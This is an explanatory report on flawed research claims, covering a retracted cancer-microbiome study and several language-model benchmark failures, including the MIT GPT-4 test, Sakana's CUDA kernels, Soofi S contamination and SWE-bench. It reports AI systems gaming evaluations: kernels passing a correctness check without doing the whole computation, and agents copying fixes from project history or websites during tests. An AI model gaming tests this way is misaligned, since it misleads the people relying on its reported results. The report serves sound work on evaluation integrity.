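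To check for contamination, the group searched its old library and found human sequence in only 583 of 59,963 genomes, or about 1%. Removing every genus with an affected genome left the classifiers about as accurate as before. But even a small share of affected genomes can matter, because a few contaminated stretches can match a great many reads when each sample contains over a million human ones. The search also probably missed some affected genomes. On a smaller library, the tool used in this search found 114, while a more sensitive tool developed by the group found 229.

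They also defended a second matching method from the 2020 paper, which had given similar results. In a simulation, it mistook only about 30 in every million human reads for microbes. But the bladder samples that the critics downloaded averaged about 300 million reads each, so even this rate would produce roughly 9,000 false microbial reads per sample.

Their answer on normalisation is stronger. They had not given the normalisation program the cancer types, and they now trained classifiers separately on samples from each sequencing centre, so that differences between centres could not help. Classifiers trained on raw and normalised counts had equivalent AUCs and ranked the genera similarly, so the normalisation was not necessary for a good score. Sepich-Poore and colleagues concede that cancer types were unevenly spread across sequencing centres and hospitals, and that correcting for centre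 and hospital could in theory have introduced information about the diagnosis, but they consider the practical effect minimal.

However, the raw counts were still mostly miscounted human reads, and human DNA and RNA can themselves differ between cancers. The group's new analysis of cleaner data is therefore a more relevant test. The group applied the critics' method to 15,512 samples and kept only 294 genera that passed further checks, most of them with known links to humans. After a newer correction for sequencing centre, classifiers choosing among 24 cancers reached an average AUC of 0.965 on tumours and 0.943 on blood. With a stricter filter and a different library, the figures were 0.950 and 0.921. The group also found differences between cancers in the critics' published counts, which the critics had never checked for such differences.

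Neither of the original faults easily explains these results, but it is still unclear whether the remaining microbes lived in the tumours or got into the samples later. Hospitals treat different mixes of cancers, and each may add its own contaminants, so a classifier could partly be recognising the hospital, as the pneumonia detectors did. Separating the data by sequencing centre does not rule this out. The newer classifiers also did less well at telling tumours from normal tissue, a task closer to diagnosis. In both reruns, they could not reliably distinguish lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, from the normal tissue beside it.

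For part of their reanalysis, Sepich-Poore and colleagues restricted the data to bacteria that a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had found in tumours. Critics have disputed that study too. Jacques Neefjes of Leiden University told The New York Times that his group had found no bacteria inside the cancer cells of 129 breast cancer samples. Ravid Straussman, who led the Weizmann work and advises Micronoma, replied that further research had confirmed the finding and that Neefjes had given too few details to evaluate his result.

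Austin and Korem, two members of the team behind the reanalysis, later challenged the argument from zeros in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025). They point out that zeros can acquire different values for legitimate reasons. A common method divides each count by an average for its own sample. If a program replaces a zero with 1, the result is 0.1 in a sample with an average of 10 and 0.01 in one with an average of 100. The value reflects how many microbes the sample contained, and since the calculation uses only that sample, it cannot leak information from other samples.

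Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, accepted the theory but called it a straw man, because the critique had never rested on that observation alone. This is only partly right, since the 2023 paper said that either fault was enough to invalidate the study, and that the success on all-zero data must have come purely from the normalisation. Austin and Korem's example shows that this last conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because normalised zeros may carry information from the rest of a sample. But the example doesn't show that the microbes named in the original paper are linked to cancer. Salzberg challenged Austin and Korem to replicate one of those links, between kidney cancer and a bacterium known only from a Siberian soda lake.

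### Retraction

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. Its notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced, cites both the critique and the defence. It says expert reviewers confirmed that "some of the findings" were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. It does not specify which findings were affected, or whether the reviewers accepted both faults.

All the authors agreed to the retraction, four months after publishing a paper that said their original conclusion was valid. Knight said in a statement to The Wall Street Journal that the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review. Both claims can be true if the conclusions now rest on the newer analyses.

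The critics first went public in early 2023 with a preprint of the *Caution* letter. Knight's group answered it in *Reply to: Caution Regarding the Specificities of Pan-Cancer Microbial Structure* "nearly three years" after the original paper. That exchange already covered the values for the shrimp virus, so the first public correction took just under three years. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues posted the fuller critique, with the recounted reads, on 31 July 2023. The retraction came about sixteen months after the first critique and eleven months after the second. The critics needed no special access for most of this work, and they commended Knight's group for publishing the data and results that made it possible.

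### The papers built on the data

Several later studies had built on the normalised table. One claimed to predict breast cancer survival from 15 microbes, including one from hot deep-sea vents. Another, by Leandro Hermida and colleagues, predicted prognosis and drug response across many cancers. After the *Nature* retraction, Hermida's team reanalysed the data with updated methods, could not reproduce the results and withdrew the paper, as Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin explain in their *Retraction Note*. The review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* dates the withdrawal to 2025.

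In 2024, the journal *iMeta* issued an expression of concern about a study of adrenal cancer, whose authors had agreed to redo their analysis. Others remain in the literature. In August 2023, Micronoma's chief executive told The New York Times that the critiques had not changed the company's plans and that a trial of its lung cancer test would start in 2024. The company did not immediately respond when Retraction Watch asked about the retraction.

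### Tumour microbes in 2025 and 2026

Salzberg's group extended its recount to 5,734 samples from 25 cancers. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* reports that the 2020 figures were often more than 1,000 times too high. When the study appeared in *Science Translational Medicine* in September 2025, Salzberg said the group had found no associations with microbes for many types of cancer, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. He told The Hospitalist that he could not prove there was no cancer microbiome, only that the ones Knight's group reported did not exist.

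Other researchers are more optimistic. *The new microbiome on the block*, a perspective article from the same month, acknowledges that the results of computational studies conflict, but holds that decades of laboratory experiments support the presence of microbes in at least a few tumour types. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a review of the field's methods, draws lessons from the retraction and still calls the close association between microbes and tumours "increasingly evident".

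Knight's group had refined its methods for a 2022 study of fungi in tumours, and other researchers still use those data. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (2026) describes the criticisms of the earlier processing and notes that the 2022 study used some of the same methods. It cites the group's own assurance that the refinements fixed the faults.

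## Language-model claims refuted within days

Almost three years passed before anyone publicly showed what was wrong with the claim about cancer microbes. Three claims about language models, made between 2023 and 2026, were refuted in anywhere from a day to roughly two weeks.

| Claim | First public version | Outsiders showed the fault | Developers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers every question in a test from MIT courses | 15 June 2023 | 17 June 2023 | 24 June 2023 |
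| Sakana AI's system makes programs 10 to 100 times faster | 20 February 2025 | By 21 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 |
| Soofi S, a German model, scores 43.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond | By 13 July 2026 | By 24 July 2026 | By 24 July 2026 |

### A perfect score at MIT

Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,550 questions from assignments and exams in 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They tested GPT-4 on 288 of them, chosen at random from those with a solution and no images, and reported a "perfect solve rate". People on Twitter restated this as GPT-4 scoring 100% on the MIT curriculum, and the preprint got more than 500 retweets in a day.

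GPT-4 first answered each question without help, then graded its own answer from 0 to 5 against the official solution. If the answer scored below 5, the question went to another round with a different prompt. One round added three similar questions with their solutions, and the next also asked for step-by-step reasoning. In other rounds, the model criticised its own answer or answered in the role of a named expert. The preprint describes this process as continuing "until achieving a perfect score".

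Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, found the preprint on the morning of 16 June. They doubted its method within an hour and its data within two, and Chowdhuri announced their critique on Twitter the next day. They found that ten test questions lacked the information needed to answer them and that a few other items were not proper questions. Together these made up about 4% of the test. One of the ten asked for the delay of a circuit that the student was supposed to have designed in an earlier part. The perfect score was therefore a sign of a fault, since an honest test-taker would have missed at least some of these items.

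The second fault was leakage through the solved examples in the prompt, which were sometimes nearly identical to the test question. This probably happened because the preprint's 4,550 "questions" are parts of 1,679 longer ones, and each part repeats the introduction to the whole question. A search for the most similar text will often return another part of the same question, whose solution may contain the answer. The students compared GPT-4 to someone "fed the answers to a test right before taking it". Zhang and colleagues had kept the full dataset private so that future models could not train on it, but this did not keep answers out of the prompt.

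The grading loop was the third fault, because it used the official solutions to decide when to stop. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of getting a question right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After $k$ attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Guessing on a four-choice question succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt, but 76% of the time with five. The loop also let the grader's mistakes inflate the score, because a question got another try when GPT-4 wrongly rejected a good answer but not when it wrongly accepted a bad one.

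The students then reran the first round, in which GPT-4 had no examples, and graded the answers by hand with help from volunteers with PhD-level expertise. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were either mostly correct or responses to invalid questions. These results cover a third of the test and only one of the prompting methods, and the students warned that they had not finished checking the grades, though the results are sometimes taken as GPT-4's true score.

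On 24 June, three MIT professors among the preprint's 15 authors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, issued a public statement. According to iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), which summarises a report in The Chronicle of Higher Education, some of the authors had not expected the preprint to go online. Solar-Lezama said that MIT instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although his co-author Iddo Drori of Boston University had assured him that they had. The authors withdrew the preprint, but the withdrawal notice cites the missing permission and does not mention that the test was faulty.

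### Speed-ups that skipped the work

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. Kernels are small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their time on such operations. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and released thousands of them.

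Other programmers timed the kernels, and one found that a kernel advertised as about 150 times faster was three times slower than the standard version. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out an error in the code and added that Sakana's own timings differed so widely that the company should have stopped to think.

Sakana's evaluation code was supposed to accept a kernel only if its output matched the standard version's. But some kernels could pass this check without doing the whole computation, which made them faster. The artifact was in the scoring program, whereas in SNLI and the X-ray collections it was in the data.

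The system's search made the flaw worse because it generated many candidate kernels and favoured the fastest ones that passed. Even a loophole that few candidates used could therefore dominate the list of best results. Sakana acknowledged on 21 February that the system had found a way to cheat, apologised, and said it had tightened the evaluation and would revise its paper. The flaw affected only some of the kernels, so it does not show that every reported speed-up was false.

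### Test questions in the practice material

A consortium of German research institutes and companies trained the open model Soofi S between March and May 2026, with funding from the German economics ministry. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) reported that Soofi S scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, scored 33.8%, or 19 fewer correct answers. They called Soofi S's result "particularly strong" and credited it mainly to the later phase of training, which used higher-quality data.

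That phase included QA-base, a collection of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks come with separate training questions, and other developers also use reworded versions of these to teach a model a test's format. But QA-base contained reworded questions from the GPQA test itself, including GPQA Diamond, and German machine translations of them. The machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch pointed this out publicly, and one of the model's developers replied that the scores would be removed.

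The program that built QA-base selected files by their labels, and it included GPQA as training material because the test was labeled "train". GPQA has no training questions, and its publishers released the whole test as a single file. Hugging Face, the website where developers share models and data, labels such a file "train" by default. When the developers checked the rest of QA-base, they found the same mistake with three more benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling), none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

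They had noticed nothing suspicious in the scores. During the later phase, GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval, a coding test not among the four affected benchmarks, rose by 18.3 points. Nobody appears to have retrained the model without the leaked questions, so it is unknown how much of GPQA Diamond's 11-point rise came from them. The consortium stresses that the affected text is a tiny fraction of the training data. This is only partly reassuring, because QA-base contains about 3.3 billion tokens, enough to hold many rewordings of a few hundred questions.

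In the revised report, the developers accept responsibility and say they have removed GPQA from all tables and figures and recalculated the averages for every model compared. They also withdrew a group of scores labelled "held-out" because it had included GPQA. The rankings did not change, according to an update of 24 July in The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). Ellamind also confirmed the model's results on private questions that the model could not have seen, which is useful evidence, although Ellamind is a member of the consortium.

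At least one version of the report was released only partly corrected. It contains a full account of the incident, but its tables still list the 43.4%. Its averages of 70.1 for English and 79.1 for German match those The Decoder published on 13 July.

The developers now select benchmark files from a checked list and search the final training data for word sequences that also appear in their tests. The list addresses the cause directly. The search would catch copied questions but could easily miss reworded ones, which were the problem here.

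### Why outsiders could work so fast

In all three cases, the developers had released the material that contained the fault. The students had test questions and a description of the grading loop, Sakana's critics had kernels they could run, and Bakouch had the practice questions. By contrast, critics of the pneumonia and cough detectors had needed data that few people could obtain.

These claims were probably refuted quickly because a single unanswerable question, slow kernel or reworded test item was enough to prove that something was wrong, and a reader could recognise it on sight. Open data alone does not explain the speed, since SNLI was public too, and its artifact, a pattern visible only across thousands of sentences, took far longer to come out.

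A large audience and implausible results also helped people find errors quickly. People looked for mistakes when they saw a perfect score and a hundredfold speed-up. The Soofi score didn't raise the same suspicion because it was well below the 50.0% scored by Qwen3.5, a Chinese model of similar size, so someone had to read the data to find the problem.

Nicolas Flores-Herr, who works on the project at Fraunhofer IAIS, told The Decoder that the discovery showed the value of openness. He has a point, because a developer who had published only the finished model could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing. Droste and colleagues note that most open models are released without their training data. Outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, as OpenAI did for a coding benchmark in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). But the Soofi developers had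 both the training data and the test questions before anyone else, and could have compared them before training.

### How far the corrections travelled

Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree*, Analytics India Magazine and the Chronicle all covered the MIT correction, and the students who wrote the critique were surprised by how well people received it. But some readers had already drawn conclusions from the original claim. The blog post *GPT-4 Is The Perfect Student* (2023) argued that universities must change how they assess students, "otherwise, we will get perfect answers every time". The technology press also reported Sakana's correction within a day of the announcement. No one seems to have compared how many people saw each claim with how many saw its correction.

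The Soofi correction spread less evenly. The Decoder put its update at the top of the original article but left in the sentence praising the GPQA result. In late August, more than a month after the discovery, Soofi-Team's own web summary, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, still had the first version's wording and did not mention the incident.

The model's main selling point, however, was its performance in German, and that claim depended little on GPQA. In June, DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* said that the model led its peer group in German. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) repeated in September that it did better than similar models on German tasks. Both statements are too broad, whether or not GPQA is counted, because Qwen3.5 averaged higher in German in the consortium's own comparison, 81.6 to 79.1. The claim holds against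 models whose developers also release their training data, the best of which averaged 72.8.

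## SWE-bench Verified: a coding benchmark abandoned by its publisher

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and for a year and a half it was the standard measure of how well AI systems fix software. The Soofi developers could correct their results by deleting the scores for one leaked test, but SWE-bench Verified had too many faults for a similar fix. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and that July OpenAI also withdrew its support for the replacement it had recommended.

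### From bug reports to test questions

Programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub report bugs in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests, which are short programs that check whether the fix works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into a benchmark. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. It also required at least one test to fail before the fix and pass after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

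A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, 438,000 lines on average. It has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch counts as correct if it passes both the tests for the bug and the tests for things that already worked.

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues checked whether models did better on older code, which they were more likely to have seen in training. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones. The small difference was weak evidence that Claude 2 had benefited little from seeing the code in training, but it didn't show whether the same was true of models that could solve most of the benchmark.

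OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety assessments to track how well models could work on their own, and its main worry was that the scores understated their ability. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. If any of the three saw a serious fault, OpenAI dropped the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the gain did not come only from easier tasks.

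The reviewers rated whether tests were too strict, but could report tests that were too lenient only in a free-text box. OpenAI also warned that training data drawn from the internet probably included the tasks.

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| Early August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | Original SWE-bench | 20% |
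| 13 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| Mid-2025 | Claude 4 Opus | Verified | Over 70% |
| About August 2025 | Best reported | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% |

Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard. OpenAI and Anthropic put the score among the headline numbers for new models, and it appeared in sales presentations, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

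### Passing without solving the problem

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., October 2024) examined the patches with which GPT-4, running in SWE-agent, had passed the original benchmark. In 32.67% of cases, the solution was in the bug report or the comments below it. Another 31.08% had passed because the tests were weak. Removing these patches lowered the score from 12.47% to 3.97%. A similar correction on Verified lowered the score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

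These corrections probably lower the scores too much. In the standard test, models see the issue but not the comments, so a solution that appeared only in the comments could not have helped. The method also assumes that a model given a hint would have failed without it. The paper is inconsistent too, giving the corrected score as 5.49% elsewhere.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu found that wrong patches could pass partly because the benchmark ran only the test files that the original programmer had changed, not the project's other tests. When they ran all the tests on patches that three leading tools had written for Verified, 7.8% of those that had passed now failed.

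Wang and colleagues then used a language model to write new tests that would distinguish each patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the fix. A different fix can still be correct, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were definitely wrong. In one example, a mathematics library was rejecting valid points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The AI's patch switched off the check in that setting, so the library would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. Overall, the researchers estimated that weak testing had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

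In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect. They wrote extra tests and repaired the program that reads the test results, which exposed 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes on Verified. Correcting these results changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard entries they studied. But their figures imply that they studied about 45 entries, so the average entry lost fewer than four patches, or less than one percentage point.

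A patch can also pass good tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI patches that had passed, with the original human fixes as a comparison, and would not have accepted many of the AI patches. Their standard is stricter than the benchmark's, since they may reject working code because it is hard to read or maintain.

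Agents, which are models that can run commands and search files, had another way to pass. Each agent works in a copy of the project, which can include history from after the bug report. SWE-bench's developers believed their software hid all of this later history, but some remained, so an agent could search it for the fix. The developers have since patched this fault.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found related problems in later versions of the benchmark. One agent looked up the accepted pull request on GitHub and reproduced it. Another found a website that displayed the hidden tests and the human fix. This leakage happens during the test, so it can help even a model that never saw the task in training.

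### Recalling the fix

Aleithan and colleagues noted that over 94% of the issues were older than the models' training data, which made contamination possible but did not demonstrate it. In June 2025, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for direct signs of contamination in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They first used a kind of partial-input baseline, in which they gave models only the project's name and the issue's text and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. For tasks from other popular projects, the paper's text gives a best result of 53%, although one of its charts shows scores of up to 56%.

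The gap remained even without the issues that mentioned a file path. Some of it may still have an innocent explanation. OpenAI had selected the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, and a clear bug report makes it easier to guess where the bug is.

In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed, asked models to rewrite them, and measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also occurred in the human version. Claude 4 Opus reached 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on a mostly newer set of tasks from the same projects. In a third test, models saw only the code before each edit, without the bug report. They reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks, depending on the model. A very short edit might match by luck, but the large differences between models suggest that memory played a part.

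The benchmark's developers published a partial defence that November. SWE-bench (2025) compared submitted patches with the human fixes, ignoring comments. On average, 6.7% of the patches in a Verified submission contained the human fix word for word, and apart from one faulty upload, no submission exceeded 13%. Since the best systems were passing over 70% of the tasks, they were evidently not just reproducing the original code. But this check would miss a model that had memorised how a bug was fixed and wrote the same fix in different code.

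*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered answer will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. But a simple bug may have only one obvious fix, so a model could give the same answer each time without having memorized it.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen by only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A second team rechecked every fault they reported.

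The audit found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests passed only if the fix was written in a particular way. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. For one task in the project Pylint, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

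The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among those OpenAI audited, which were tasks its model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* describes the 59.4% as the share of o3's failures caused by flawed tests, but OpenAI found only that the tasks were faulty, and o3 might have failed some of them anyway.

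Epoch AI, a research group, viewed the benchmark more favourably. It found 85 tasks that no leading system had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate across all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid, which Epoch considered relatively low. The estimate leaves out invalid tasks that at least one system had passed, which probably explains some of the difference from OpenAI's figure. Epoch also cautioned that Verified mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects.

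OpenAI began to suspect contamination after its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a new parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, human fix and tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

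All three models reproduced details of some tasks from memory. Given a task's ID number and part of its description, GPT-5.2 produced the human-written fix, including a condition about passwords that was not in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the ID number alone.

The Claude example is weaker evidence. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the human fix had deleted those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, so a model could have learned them without seeing the solution. OpenAI also did not report how many tasks each model recognised, so its examples show that contamination existed but not how many points it added to scores.

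OpenAI stopped reporting the score, asked other developers to do the same and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Others had found most of these faults first. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with pointing out many of the problems it tried to fix in 2024. The correction lag for Verified was two months, from its release to the paper by Aleithan and colleagues. OpenAI retired Verified 16 months after that paper and eight months after Liang and colleagues published their evidence of memorisation. OpenAI's two stated reasons did not include the weak tests that several academic groups had measured.

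Other developers kept using the score. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists scores of 79% to 81% for models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. Ganhotra notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it added a footnote saying its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised.

### Errors in opposite directions

Contamination raises scores and unfair tests lower them, but the two errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose a share $u$ of the tasks have unfair tests. A model solves a share $a$ of the fair tasks, and passes a share $m$ of the unfair ones because it remembers the hidden details. Its score is

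$$\text{score} = (1-u)\,a + u\,m$$

If the share of unfair tasks, $u$, is 16.4%, a model that solves 90% of the fair tasks and has memorized nothing scores 75.2%. A weaker model that solves 85% of the fair tasks but has memorized the details of half the unfair ones scores higher, at 79.3%.

Unfair tasks matter most near the top of the scale. In 2024, GPT-4o solved a third of the tasks, and many fair ones remained unsolved. By 2026 the best models had solved most of the fair tasks, so further gains depended more on the unfair ones.

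OpenAI wrote that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world ability. That is plausible for the last few points but not for the whole rise from 33% to 81%. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, and Wang and colleagues estimate that weak tests added about six. Most of the rise would remain after subtracting both. Memorization may also have raised scores on fair tasks, but nobody has measured by how much.

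### SWE-bench Pro

The company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and to resist contamination. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 are public, 858 are held back and 276 come from startups' code. Leading models scored much lower on it than on Verified. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, switched its public dashboard to the new test, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

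*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes a user's audit of 100 random tasks, which relied partly on Claude's analysis. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task required a wrong answer because the benchmark had copied tests from before the project Flipt fixed an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of". A commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers, but got no reply.

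In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The firm replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE, which raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

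OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). People reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the true number may be higher.

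The faults were much like those in Verified: overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. The Decoder reports one example in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. OpenAI retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it and did not name a successor.

The audit also casts doubt on the 80.3% score. The engineers found only 482 of the 731 tasks were not broken, but that score means passing 587, so the top system must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. Lucky guesses may explain some of these, and the rest may come from remembered or copied fixes.

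Cursor measured the effect of copying more directly by removing the project history and limiting internet access to the sites needed to install software. Claude Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is still three times the best score when the eight-month rise began, so most of the improvement does not seem to depend on looking up answers during the test. These restrictions cannot remove what a model learned in training.

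*SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark with newer tasks, provides some evidence on that point by comparing models' successful patches with the human ones. On a scale where 1 means identical added lines, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35, without the cluster of near-perfect matches that recitation would produce. Like the similar check on Verified, this makes word-for-word copying unlikely but cannot rule out vaguer memories.

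### Ganhotra's audit trail

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for such benchmarks. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, and what checks were made for leakage. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for that part.

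Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests, which outsiders cannot check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the test contained. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the overall results of its two audits but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot rescore models on the sound tasks alone.

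Publishing a record once would not be enough, because at least the checks for memorised fixes have to be repeated for each new model. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings and instructions with SWE-bench Verified in 2024, which is much of what Ganhotra asks for. But the reviewers had focused on vague descriptions and strict tests, and no review of the tasks could have revealed what later models would learn in training.

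## Whether evaluation practice changed

Almost every correction described so far came with advice on avoiding similar problems, but advice shows little about practice. Better evidence comes from how researchers built new tests afterwards, which checks they published, and how often the old faults came back. By that standard, dataset design has changed the most. Some new benchmarks also report quick checks for artifacts, but they aren't required to, and well-cited papers still contain familiar kinds of leakage.

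### Datasets designed to block shortcuts

In visual question answering, a model sees a photograph and answers a question about it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that many questions in the main dataset of the time could be answered correctly without the photograph. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" would have been right 87% of the time. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they rarely asked about a clock tower, for example, unless the picture contained one.

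Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second photograph for each question, similar to the first but with a different answer. A model that doesn't use the photographs gives the same answer for both, so it can be right about at most one. (Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments work on the same principle.) On the balanced dataset, a model given only the questions still scored about 44%, compared with about 62% for the best model tested with both questions and photographs.

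Finding a partner for every question takes a lot of human work, and adversarial filtering automates much of it. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used this method for *SWAG*, a test in which a model reads the start of a scene and picks the most likely of four endings. A language model wrote many wrong endings for each scene. The researchers trained classifiers to spot the wrong endings by their style, replaced the easily spotted ones, and repeated the process until the classifiers did little better than chance.

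People answered 88% of SWAG's questions correctly, while the best model when SWAG was released scored under 60%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. BERT still scored about 75% when Zellers and colleagues hid the beginnings of the scenes, so the filter used to build SWAG had removed the cues its own classifiers could find but left others that a stronger model could use. In 2019 they rebuilt the test as *HellaSwag*, using BERT as the filter. BERT's score fell below 50%, while people scored above 95%.

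In adversarial collection, people search for examples that a model gets wrong. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked writers for hypotheses that a current model would mislabel. Other people checked the ones it did mislabel. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

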